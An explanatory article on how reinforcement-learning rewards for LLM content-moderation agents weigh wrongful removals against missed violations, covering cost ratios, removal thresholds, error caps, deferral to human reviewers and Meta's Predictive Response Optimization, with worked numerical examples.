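# Weighing wrongful removals against missed violations in rewards for content-moderation agents

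## What a moderation agent is rewarded for, and the two ways it can be wrong

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments, images, videos and advertisements may stay on an online platform under its rules. Human reviewers and software have long shared this work. Large language models (LLMs), which can follow written instructions and explain their answers in prose, are now taking over a growing part of it. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, LLMs have replaced half of all human review requests, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026).

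A content-moderation agent is a model that applies a written policy to an item and returns a decision. Developers can train such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule gives each of the model's answers a number (the reward) and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The agent can err by removing a post that breaks no rule (over-removal, or a false positive) or by leaving up a post that breaks one (under-enforcement, or a false negative). Unless the agent becomes more skilled, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other, so the reward sets, explicitly or by default, how many errors of one kind are acceptable to prevent one of the other.

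### One post in training

Suppose a platform forbids private sales of firearms and ammunition but allows sales of clothing, cases and other accessories. A user writes: "Clearing out my late father's hunting gear, rifle case included. Message me for prices."

A program combines the policy, the post and an instruction to review the post into a single prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, built prompts of this kind for three moderation tasks at Meta. Their example prompt also includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts, and it breaks the policy into steps, each with a yes-or-no question. For the hunting gear, one question might be whether the post offers anything for sale, and the next whether any of the goods is a firearm or ammunition. The model writes out its reasoning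 and ends with a structured answer whose last line is "true" or "false". The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also take a policy and an item and return a conclusion with its reasoning. Because the policy is included in each prompt, a developer can rewrite a rule without retraining the model.

The training program compares the verdict with a reference label, the answer recorded as correct for the post. OpenAI trained the internal predecessor of its open models this way, rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. Good labels are slow to make. Liu and colleagues describe policy staff who label a few hundred examples to set the standard and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers. Those reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week, and the labels often need several rounds of correction.

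Some developers use cheaper labels. In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), also at Meta, trained a detector of misleading advertisements on about 120,000 examples, mostly labelled by a larger AI model, and kept expert-corrected labels for a test set of about 2,000. They expected some of the training labels to be wrong. A reward computed from a wrong label looks like any other reward. If the label marks the hunting post as a firearm sale, training pushes the agent towards removing it and similar posts, and the training curve still goes up.

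Suppose the label correctly marks the post as harmless, since a rifle case is not a rifle. The model answers the same prompt eight times. Six answers leave the post up and earn one point each; two remove it and earn nothing. The algorithm (often Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group) then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like those six more likely. This repeats over many posts. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), staff compare a trained model's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before the model makes live decisions.

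Moderation agents are rarely rewarded only for reaching the right verdict. When Liu and colleagues rewarded little else, the model's written reasoning shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50 and did little more than assert a label. They added rewards for correct format, for reasoning of a suitable length, and for reasoning that another model or a human judged faithful to the policy, and gave all four parts equal weight. These additions improve how the agent reaches a verdict, but they do not by themselves penalize one kind of wrong verdict more than the other.

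### Four outcomes, and how to count them

Each decision falls into one of four cells. Take an invented stream of 10,000 posts, of which 200 break the rule:

| | Agent removes | Agent leaves up | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating | 150 (correct removal) | 50 (under-enforcement) | 200 |
| Harmless | 100 (over-removal) | 9,700 (correct leave-up) | 9,800 |
| Total | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of posts that violate the rules (here 200 of 10,000, or 2%). Recall is the share of violating posts that the agent removed (150 of 200, or 75%). Precision is the share of removed posts that violated the rules (150 of 250, or 60%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the agent removed (100 of 9,800, or about 1%).

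The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of removals that were wrong, which is 100 of 250, or 40%. Both are calculated from the same 100 wrongly removed posts. Dividing by all the harmless posts in the stream gives the false-positive rate, and dividing by everything the agent removed gives the share of removals that were wrong. A platform could therefore truthfully report that its agent spares 99% of harmless posts even though 40% of its removals were mistakes. The gap is this wide because harmless posts far outnumber violating ones. To interpret a moderation system's "error rate", readers need to know what the errors were divided by.

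Published figures show that a system's accuracy, precision and recall can differ widely. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the numbers that large platforms reported to the European Union for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy (the share of all decisions that were correct) of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. Taken at face value, this means that nearly everything the system acted on was violating, but that it missed almost half of all violations. The platforms reported these values themselves and broke them down differently, so they are a poor basis for ranking platforms. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a lower global enforcement precision for Facebook, around 91%.

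The agents do much worse on harder tasks. In one of the tasks that Liu and colleagues studied, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with all four reward parts reached a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.71. Nearly half of what it flagged was harmless, and it still missed more than a quarter of the violations. With rewards for accuracy and format alone, the figures were 0.43 and 0.58, so training with all four parts improved both measures. An agent at a given level of skill has to trade one kind of error against the other, but a more skilful agent can make fewer of both. The test was small, though, so the uncertainty range on the 0.54 precision figure runs from 0.43 to 0.67.

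Companies sometimes report on both kinds of error in one claim. Meta has said that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and find 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports this claim alongside complaints from Meta employees that the systems take down posts they should leave alone, particularly in languages other than English. The "mistakes" are presumably over-removals, and the extra violations are a gain in recall. Meta did not give the human reviewers' error counts, so we can't use these percentages to fill in any cell of a table like the one above. The percentages are also consistent with the employees' complaints, since an average can improve while results in some languages get worse.

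### Why one point per correct answer is a choice about costs

A reward of one point for a correct verdict and zero for a wrong one looks neutral. It does, however, fix a price for each error. Define the cost of over-removal, c_O, as what the agent forfeits by removing a harmless post: the reward for leaving it up minus the reward for removing it. Define the cost of under-enforcement, c_U, as what it forfeits by leaving up a violating post: the reward for removing it minus the reward for leaving it up. Under the one-point rule,

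c_O = 1 − 0 = 1 and c_U = 1 − 0 = 1.

The one-point rule treats wrongful removals and missed violations as equally bad. That would be reasonable if removing an innocent joke and leaving up a credible threat did equal harm. Few people would accept this for every rule on a platform, but a developer who uses the one-point rule assumes it for all of them.

Two agents that make the same number of mistakes earn the same reward, even if they make different kinds of mistakes. The agent in the table makes 100 over-removals and misses 50 violations, so it earns 9,850 points. A more reluctant agent that makes 20 over-removals and misses 130 violations would also earn 9,850 points, although its precision is higher (78% against 60%) and its recall is less than half as good (35% against 75%). If the penalty were five points for a missed violation and one for an over-removal, the first agent would be clearly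 better, losing 350 points against 670. If the penalties were swapped, the reluctant agent would be better, losing 230 points against 550, even though the posts and the agents' skill are unchanged.

In Ahmed and colleagues' system, the reward does not quite match the goal. The reward is 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 if not, so it weights both kinds of error equally. Their main measure of success, however, is how well the system identifies legitimate advertisements, which they call the operationally significant measure because false positives would block legitimate ads. Their comparison methods also suggest that weighting the two errors equally does not determine the balance an agent ends up with. Two of these methods gave equal credit for correct answers in either class. Reinforcement learning on whether the answer was correct produced a model that cleared 82% of legitimate ads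 and caught 90% of misleading ones. Retraining the model on those of its own reasoning traces that had ended in the correct answer produced one that cleared 72% and caught 92%.

A reward can give partial credit. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to moderate short-video advertisements at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Its correctness score is 1 if the model names both the right kind of risk and the right type of violation, 0.5 if it gets only the kind of risk right, and 0 otherwise, with further points for format and the quality of the reasoning. The half point is meant to reward partial understanding, but the scoring may also penalize the two errors unequally. If a harmless ad counts as its own category, as the "No Risk" class in the dataset suggests, then clearing it earns a full point and flagging it earns nothing, so c_O, the reward lost by flagging it, is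 1 on this score. Missing a violating ad also earns nothing, but flagging it under the wrong heading earns only a half point or nothing. When the model is unsure of the heading, flagging therefore earns less than a full point on average, so c_U, the reward lost by missing the violation, is below 1. The paper does not present this as a decision to tolerate missed violations, and the other parts of the reward may offset it, but a scoring detail can penalize one error less than the other without anyone intending it.

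### Errors against the policy, errors against the law

All of this assumes that people agree on what counts as a violation, but in public debate they often don't. Platforms forbid much that the law permits, such as spam, nudity and many kinds of insult, so a removal can be correct under the platform's rules and still take down lawful speech.

Most moderation enforces the platform's own rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each restriction they impose, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025 platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, rather than to remove content reported as illegal. Some of the affected content may still have been illegal, because the figure reflects only the ground the platform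 cited. Trujillo and colleagues found that several platforms cite their terms even where the law would also apply. LinkedIn and Pinterest state that they do this. Only Snapchat systematically used the database field for such overlaps, and it marked 28.9% of its terms-based actions as also involving illegal content.

Critics of over-removal often judge removals by whether the content was legal. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) examined deleted comments in France, Germany and Sweden and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of them, depending on the sample, were legal. The comments came from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the three countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden*. These figures are strong evidence that moderation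 there reached well beyond illegal speech, but weak evidence of how often moderators misapplied their rules, because a legal comment may still break them. Some of the pages also had their own content rules in addition to the platforms', so not every deletion should be attributed to Facebook or YouTube.

In the invented table, 150 of the agent's 250 removals were correct under the policy. Suppose that 30 of those 150 posts were also illegal and that everything else the agent removed was lawful. Then 40% of removals were wrong under the policy, while 88% (220 of 250) took down lawful speech. The platform and its critic can agree on every row of the data and still report numbers that differ by more than a factor of two. They disagree about whether the rule should exist, and no change to the agent's accuracy would settle that.

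An agent's reward depends on whether its verdict matches a label made under the policy, so the reward can only reflect departures from that policy. From here on, "error" therefore means a decision that departs from the policy the agent is enforcing, unless the law is specified as the standard.

The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, where platforms file explanations of their moderation decisions, listed about 3.7 billion explanations for a 180-day period in 2026, 42% of them for fully automated decisions. This total is a poor guide to social media because, as Maynard points out in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of entries, almost all of them delisted products. Trujillo and colleagues provide a better figure for social media, counting 630 million decisions that eight large social platforms filed for the second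 half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. If one in a hundred of those was wrong, the platforms made about 34,000 mistaken restrictions a day in the EU alone. The count excludes violating posts that the platforms left up, because a platform files an explanation only when it acts.

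## How the costs of errors become a reward and a removal threshold

Many posts leave doubt about whether they break a rule. The user selling a late father's hunting gear mentioned a rifle case and no rifle, but might still have a rifle to sell. Suppose 30% of posts worded like this one turn out to be firearm sales. Whether the agent should remove the post then depends on how heavily the reward penalizes each kind of error.

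### From four rewards to one threshold

A reward for verdicts has four entries, one for each combination of verdict and truth:

| | Violating | Harmless |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| Remove | A | B |
| Leave up | C | D |

Let p be the probability that the post is violating. The expected rewards are

remove: p·A + (1 − p)·B
leave up: p·C + (1 − p)·D

Removal has the higher expected reward when

p·(A − C) > (1 − p)·(D − B).

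The first bracket is the cost of under-enforcement, c_U, and the second is the cost of over-removal, c_O. Solving p·c_U > (1 − p)·c_O for p gives the removal threshold:

t = c_O / (c_O + c_U).

The reasoning is ordinary decision theory. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states it in the form that machine-learning researchers usually cite. The paper also gives a condition that is easy to overlook, which is that both costs must be positive. If the reward for removing a harmless post is mistakenly set at least as high as the reward for leaving it up, and missed violations are still penalized, the best policy is to remove everything.

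Under the one-point rule, both costs are 1, so t is 0.5 and the hunting post stays up. If a missed violation costs four times as much as a wrongful removal (c_O = 1, c_U = 4), t falls to 0.2 and the post comes down, although it is probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

To see the effect on a whole stream, suppose the agent gives each of the 10,000 invented posts from the first section a calibrated score, meaning that 30% of the posts scored 0.3 violate the rules, and likewise for other scores.

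| Score | Posts | Violating | Harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| about 0.003 | 9,550 | 30 | 9,520 |

A threshold of 0.2 removes the top three groups, which produces the 100 over-removals and 50 missed violations in the earlier table. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the top two, which produces 30 over-removals and 80 missed violations. The second agent makes fewer mistakes (110 against 150), but its weighted total is higher (350 against 300) when a missed violation counts four times as much as an over-removal.

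### Why only some differences between rewards matter

The threshold depends on the four rewards only through the differences A − C and D − B, so a developer could add 100 points to both rewards for harmless posts without changing the best decision on any post. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, state the general rule that adding a constant to both entries for one true class changes no decision. Multiplying all four rewards by the same positive number also changes no decision, so the threshold depends only on the ratio of c_O to c_U.

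This makes it easy to set a different cost ratio from the one intended. Suppose correct verdicts earn +1 and wrong ones −1. Both costs are then 2, because an error loses the +1 and incurs the −1. A developer who wants missed violations to count double might change the penalty for them from −1 to −2. That raises c_U from 2 to 3, which is only 1.5 times c_O, and the threshold falls to 0.4 instead of the intended 0.33. A penalty of −3 gives the intended two-to-one ratio, and −7 would give four to one.

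Elkan warns about a related mistake, measuring the entries from different baselines. A widely used dataset of German loan applicants came with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for both correct decisions. But a refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same entry. The cost of 1 treats the profit the bank missed as a loss.

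The faulty table still leads to the right loan decisions because the differences within each class (5 and 1) are correct, but its totals are misleading. The same is true of moderation rewards. If catching a violation earns 4 points and leaving up a harmless post earns 1, a perfect agent collects 10,600 points from the invented stream, and 11,200 on a day with twice as many violations among the same number of posts. Its average reward rises even though its performance hasn't changed. Scoring correct verdicts at 0, missed violations at −4 and wrongful removals at −1 gives the same threshold without this effect.

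### Getting a probability to compare with the threshold

A developer can build the costs into the training reward, so that the agent's verdicts already reflect them, or train the agent only to be correct and apply the costs afterwards through the threshold. Elkan recommended the second approach for the classifiers of the time, and Liu and colleagues also use it at Meta. Their accuracy reward treats the two errors alike, and they then choose a threshold on a validation set to meet a target for precision and recall or for cost. With this approach, the platform can later revise the costs without retraining anything.

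The method needs scores that reflect the model's uncertainty, which models that reason before answering tend not to produce. Such a model has usually reached a verdict in its written reasoning before it gives its final "true" or "false", so the probability it assigns to that last word is close to 0 or 1. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 then changes few decisions. Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to average the probability over several separately sampled chains of reasoning, which raised recall at 90% precision by 0.03 to 0.05 on one task, with gains levelling off after about four samples. The second, used on another task, was to have the model give a first verdict, answer some factual sub-questions (such as whether the post contains a link) and then give a final verdict, which raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59.

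Overconfident scores are an old problem. Elkan noted that naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method, give probabilities that are too extreme but often rank examples in the right order, and advised finding the threshold by experiment. Ling and Sheng describe how to do this on held-out data. This method works when the ranking is good, but it can't separate posts that all score 0.99. Building the costs of errors into the reward instead avoids the need for a score, provided that training preserves those costs.

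### A price on each error, or a cap on one

Setting c_O and c_U means stating how many wrongful removals one missed violation is worth, which many people would rather not do. Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, remark that such costs are sometimes "difficult or immoral" to assign. They also describe a method that doesn't need them, which caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. Statisticians call this Neyman–Pearson classification, after the theory of hypothesis testing that works the same way.

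Suppose the platform allows at most 65 wrongful removals per 10,000 posts. The agent should remove the highest-scoring posts first. Removing the top two groups uses up 30 of the 65. The remaining 35 allow the agent to remove half of the group that scores 0.3, which catches 15 more violations and reaches the cap. Allowing one more wrongful removal in that group would let the agent catch another 30/70, or about 0.43, of a violation.

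That exchange rate is a price. To find the best policy under a cap, one can minimize

M + λ·(W − 65),

where M is the number of missed violations, W the number of wrongful removals and λ (the multiplier) a charge for each wrongful removal. For a single post, removing adds λ·(1 − p) to the expected total and leaving it up adds p, so removal is better when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This is the earlier threshold with c_O = λ and c_U = 1. With λ = 0.43 it comes to 0.3, the score of the group where the cap binds. A platform with this cap therefore acts as if one missed violation were as bad as 2.3 wrongful removals, whether or not anyone there would have agreed to the figure. Constrained reinforcement learning can find λ during training, by raising it while the agent exceeds the cap and lowering it when there is room to spare. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via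 Cost-sensitive Learning*, use the same link between caps and prices to solve problems with more than two classes, which would suit a platform that wants a separate limit for each kind of content.

A fixed penalty for wrongful removals and a cap on their number can lead to different decisions when conditions change. Suppose a spam wave doubles the violating posts in every group but leaves the number of harmless posts unchanged. Under the cap, the agent removes the same kinds of post as before, but each extra wrongful removal would now catch 0.86 of a violation. The implied penalty for a wrongful removal has doubled, although nobody decided that it should. An agent with the old penalty and updated scores would remove the whole third group and make 100 wrongful removals. The cap protects harmless users during the wave but lets more spam through.

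A cap is therefore easier to defend when the limit has its own justification. For example, the platform may have promised its users a certain error rate, or its appeals staff may be able to handle only so many complaints a day. A cap is also easier to defend when nobody can put the two harms on one scale. It's still worth working out how many missed violations the cap implicitly accepts to avoid one wrongful removal, because a committee that approved a 1% cap might balk at that trade-off. Where the harms can be compared and volumes swing from week to week, a penalty for each wrongful removal makes more sense, because a cap puts no penalty on the 64th wrongful removal and forbids the 66th, while few harms change that abruptly.

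Caps are also hard to guarantee from a finite sample. Take a 1% cap on the false-positive rate and a sample of 1,000 harmless posts with expert labels. A threshold set to remove exactly 10 of the posts meets the cap on the sample but, if ties between scores are rare, has about a 58% chance of exceeding 1% on the full stream. Feng and colleagues describe picking a stricter threshold by counting down the ranked scores. To keep the chance of a breach below 5% here, the threshold may remove at most 4 of the 1,000 posts, which sacrifices some recall. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) states more generally that no method that converges on the ideal capped classifier can guarantee the cap on a finite sample.

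Some targets imply relative weights for the two errors without stating any weights or caps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, prove that maximizing a ratio such as F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall, is equivalent to minimizing a cost-weighted loss whose weights depend on the best value attainable. For F1, if that best value is F, the weights are c_O = F for a wrongful removal and c_U = 2 − F for a missed violation. When the best attainable F1 is 0.6, a missed violation counts as much as 2.3 wrongful removals. If a better model raises the best F1 to 0.9, that number drops to 1.2 and the removal threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.45, even though the target is still F1.

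### Sending doubtful posts to a person

So far the agent has had to decide every post alone. Most platforms also let it refer a post to a human reviewer. Let h be the cost of one review, in the same units as the other costs, and assume for the moment that the reviewer is always right. The expected losses are then

leave up: p·c_U
remove: (1 − p)·c_O
review: h

Review has the lowest expected cost when p is between h/c_U and 1 − h/c_O. With c_O = 1, c_U = 4 and h = 0.3, the agent should leave up posts with p below 0.075, remove those above 0.7 and refer the rest. Without review, the single threshold was 0.2. In the invented stream, 350 posts go to reviewers. Over-removals fall from 100 to 10 and missed violations from 50 to 30, and the total cost, including reviews, falls from 300 to 235.

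The review band narrows as h rises and closes when h reaches the expected loss of an automatic decision at the old threshold. That loss is c_O·c_U/(c_O + c_U), or 0.8 here.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe two fixed thresholds of this kind as existing practice and object to them. Reviewers are scarce. The paper cites 2023 Facebook figures of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Referring a post on a busy day delays the review of others, and harmful posts keep collecting views while they wait, so h should rise with the queue. Their proposed rule refers a post only if the expected loss from deciding it automatically, over the time it would stay live, exceeds a measure of how many similar posts are already waiting.

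They also point out that a review has value beyond the post itself, because the reviewers' verdicts become training data, while posts that the agent decides alone yield none. Their system therefore reserves a place in the queue for a post whose label would teach the model the most, which in effect lowers h for unfamiliar material.

Like the simple rule above, their model assumes that reviewers see the truth. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) gives a more general loss, in which the system pays for the machine's errors when the machine decides and for the human's when the human does. Let e_O be the share of harmless posts that the reviewer wrongly removes, and e_U the share of violating posts that the reviewer misses. The expected loss from review becomes

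h + (1 − p)·e_O·c_O + p·e_U·c_U.

If both error rates are 10%, the band for review shrinks to between 0.108 and 0.46:

| Reviewer | h | Leave up below | Remove above | Posts reviewed per 10,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always right | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.70 | 350 |
| Always right, long queue | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.3 | 0.108 | 0.46 | 100 |

A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten is thus worth consulting on less than a third as many of these posts as a perfect one. The fraction may be even smaller, since a reviewer's average error rate probably understates the rate on doubtful posts. The value of consulting a reviewer depends on whether they do better than the agent on the post in question. *AI, Meet Human* gives satire and implied meanings as cases where people should do better, because they know more of the context.

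The reviewer can be a language model instead of a person. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) use "experts" that include language models of different sizes, and they penalize each expert for its own mistakes and for being used. They warn that a trained router tends to send nearly everything to whichever expert is best on most inputs and to neglect the specialists. A platform that adds a reviewer for one dialect or one kind of scam could have the same problem.

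### Warnings, reduced reach and identity checks

Besides removing a post or an account, a platform can attach a warning, show the post to fewer people, or ask the account holder to prove who they are. The expected loss of each action is the harm that remains if the target is violating, weighted by p, plus the burden on the user if the target is harmless, weighted by 1 − p.

Suppose that reducing a post's reach prevents 70% of the harm from a violating post, leaving a loss of 1.2 out of 4, and causes a loss of 0.1 to the author if the post is harmless. The expected loss is then 1.2p + 0.1(1 − p). When no reviewers are available, this is lower than the expected loss from either removing the post or leaving it up if p is between about 0.03 and 0.43. At p = 0.2, removing the post and leaving it up both have an expected loss of 0.8, while reducing its reach lowers the loss to 0.32. Adjusting the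 removal threshold could not achieve this, because the threshold only determines whether to remove a post or leave it up.

Giving the agent more actions doesn't always help. If users click past a warning, for example, it annoys the authors of harmless posts and prevents no harm. Leaving the post up is then at least as good whether or not the post breaks the rules, so the agent should never choose the warning.

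The 70% in this example is an assumption, and for real actions somebody has to measure it. A puzzle that stops some bots may not slow others, and some harmless users will complete an identity check in seconds while others give up on the platform. Meta has built a system that learns these effects from experience.

### Predictive Response Optimization

Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Response Optimization*, a USENIX Security paper, that the goal is to choose the action that best balances abuse prevented against harm to ordinary users, and that detecting abuse is only a means to that goal. They tested their system on scraping, the automated harvesting of users' information, so its decisions concern accounts rather than posts.

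They first define the goal as minimizing abuse while keeping each kind of cost within a budget. Solving that for all accounts at once is too slow, so they replace the budgets with weights. In their illustration, a weight of w means that blocking one legitimate post is as bad as letting through w spam posts. In the notation used here, w is c_O/c_U, so w is 0.25 when c_U is four times c_O. They note that the weights sometimes equal the multipliers on the budgets, but not in general.

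For the tests they measured three things per account over a set period after each action. Abuse was the number of scraping requests, weighted by how much personal information each returned. The two costs were lost days of activity, on the theory that wrongly treated users stay away, and days on which the user filed a bug report. The system then works as follows:

1. For every pair of metric and action, it fits a separate statistical model to past accounts that received that action. The inputs include the account's age, its scores from existing detectors and the actions already taken against it. With three metrics and nine possible actions, Instagram needed 27 models.
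2. When an account comes up for a decision, the models predict each metric under each action, relative to doing nothing.
3. The system multiplies the predictions by their weights, adds them up and takes the action with the best total. It draws each prediction from a range of plausible values, so it sometimes tries an action whose effects are still uncertain and learns from the result.
4. Every day it retrains the models. To keep within the budgets, it also replays a sample of the previous day's accounts under alternative weights and adopts the set that allows least abuse without overspending.

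Suppose a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) would prevent 500 scraping requests from an account and lose 0.1 days of activity, while disabling the account would prevent 900 requests and lose 3 days. If a lost day counts as much as 200 requests, the CAPTCHA scores 500 − 20 = 480 and disabling scores 900 − 600 = 300, so the system uses the CAPTCHA. If a lost day counts as much as 100 requests, the scores are 490 and 600, so the system disables the account.

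The tests ran in 2023 on accounts that at least one detector had flagged at a threshold with 90% precision. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned each account to the new system or to the existing hand-written rules, with about 546,000 accounts in each group on Instagram and 495,000 on Facebook. Over two weeks on Instagram, weighted scraping requests fell by 59%, from 16,700 to 6,830 per account, and days active rose by 1.4%. On Facebook, scraping fell by 4.5%, from 3,540 to 3,380, with no statistically significant change in either cost.

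The gap between 59% and 4.5% is largely due to the rules the system replaced. Instagram's rule was a single threshold that disabled an account if a detector's score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. Facebook's rules already used the account's age and history to choose between disabling it and sending it through a recovery process. The team had also spent less effort tuning the Facebook version, which had fewer actions to choose from. The Instagram figure is therefore the better guide to what a platform might gain by replacing a single threshold, while the Facebook figure better indicates what it might still gain if it already has sensible rules.

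Both figures combine the effect of having more actions with the effect of having more information, because the new system used far more information about each account than the old rules did (201 inputs on Instagram). Two other experiments better isolate the effect of more actions, since each added one action to a system that was already running. On Facebook, logging an account out everywhere and then allowing only one session at a time cut automated requests by 3.0%. On Instagram, adding a warning that users had to acknowledge cut weighted scraping by 15%. The added action therefore reduced abuse in both experiments, with no significant change in the time people spent on the platform.

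The gain from any one action may not last. The system chose the Instagram warning 13% of the time when it was new, but 4% a month later, because some scrapers had learned to get past it and the daily retraining had adjusted for this. Retraining also helped when a bug stopped some people from finishing an identity check that asked for photographs of their face. The system stopped using the check within two days of the bug's appearance, without an engineer's intervention.

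In another experiment, the system had been sending verification codes by text message freely because its reward did not count their cost. When the team included this cost in the reward, spending on messages fell by 80% with no significant change in scraping. A reward that omits a harm gives it no weight, and this presumably applies to an author's lost audience too.

The measures of harm to users were the weak part of the system. On Instagram, the model for bug reports had a normalized error of 1.13, worse than the score of 1 it would have received for predicting zero for everyone. Fewer than three users in a thousand filed a report, so the model had little data to learn from. Reports on Instagram rose by 12% under the new system. The increase was not statistically significant, but with so few reports the test could easily have missed a real increase. Days active is a more reliable measure,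 but it doesn't capture the harm to a wrongly challenged user who puts up with the challenge and keeps using the platform. It would be a poor measure on its own for post removals, because someone whose argument was wrongly removed may still log in the next day. Wilson and colleagues leave open whether the method works for other kinds of abuse.

They also note that the budgets fail to protect "power users", who break no rules but use the platform so heavily that they look automated. Power users are so few that the system can challenge them repeatedly with almost no effect on the overall averages. They suggest giving such groups their own cost measure or action. They had already done something similar when the system seemed too harsh on people using Instagram through a mobile browser. After they added that group's days of activity as a separate cost, its activity rose by 68% and scraping fell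 by 12%, although this compared one week with another and was not a randomized test.

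## Setting the weights for different kinds of harm

A platform that treats a missed violation as four times as bad as a wrongful removal needs a reason for choosing four. Training can't provide that reason, because the reward only reflects the weights its designers chose. Those weights are easier to estimate and debate when the designers break each kind of harm into parts.

### What each error costs

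The simplest estimate for a violating post is severity times exposure:

c_U = s × v

Here s is the harm per thousand views, and v is the number of further views, in thousands, that removal would prevent. Past views don't count, so a post that reaches most of its audience within an hour has a high c_U at upload and a much lower one the next day. Exposure also depends on how quickly the post comes down after the agent misses it. A user's report might bring it down within the hour, but if reports go unanswered it can stay up for weeks.

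A November 2025 Reuters investigation, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes such a case. Hackers took over a Canadian air force recruiter's Facebook account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. She reported the account at once and asked her friends to do the same, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later, a former colleague told her he had lost C$40,000. The scammers defrauded at least four more of her military colleagues before Meta took the account offline. The police traced some of the money to Nigerian bank accounts but had little hope of recovering it.

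For a harmless post, the matching estimate is the daily loss to the speaker and the audience, times the number of days until the platform restores the post:

c_O = (l_speaker + l_audience) × T

T should be an average over all wrongly removed posts, including those that stay down permanently or almost permanently. If a platform restores four out of five in two days and the fifth after 300 days, T is about 62 days, almost all of it due to the posts restored late. A platform that corrects its mistakes quickly has a lower c_O, and so can justify a lower removal threshold.

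Doubling a post's audience leaves the removal threshold unchanged if it doubles both the harm of missing a violation and the harm of removing a harmless post. A large audience is therefore a better reason to review a post sooner than to remove it on thin evidence.

Some harms don't grow with views or end when a post is restored. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a ruling by the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, concerns an Instagram account that posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The danger to her depended little on the number of viewers, since one person willing to act would have been enough to harm her. Restoring an account also doesn't undo the accusation that its owner broke the rules. Accounting for harms like these requires adding a fixed amount to c_U or c_O.

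The formulas also don't account for how harm is distributed. Mild annoyance to many thousands of people can add up to the same total as one person's fear for her life. Designers who think harm is worse when one person bears all of it have to set s to reflect that.

### Illustrative weights for five harms

The weights below are invented to show the arithmetic. One unit is the loss from hiding an ordinary harmless post for a day, and in every row the only action is to hide the item.

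| Harm | Severity per 1,000 views | Views prevented (thousands) | c_U | Daily loss if harmless | Days to restoration | c_O | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spam | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Scam advertising | 2 | 10 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Graphic violence | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Child sexual abuse material | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |

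Hate speech and graphic violence have moderate thresholds because wrongful removals in these categories often affect valuable speech. People quote slurs to condemn them, and news reports use terrorist footage. Douek gives the second example in *Governing Online Speech* (2021), a law review article on how platforms should choose between errors.

The spam row may look too lenient, given how much spam platforms remove. A single spam post does little harm, but large volumes of spam crowd out other content, which would raise s. Mistakes can also be easy to fix. If an email filter moves a harmless message to a folder where the user finds it two or three hours later, T is about 0.1, c_O falls to 0.1 and the threshold drops to 0.17. Douek uses spam filtering as her example of an error trade-off that the public has come to accept, and thinks that increasingly accurate filters helped. Being able to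 recover messages easily probably helped too.

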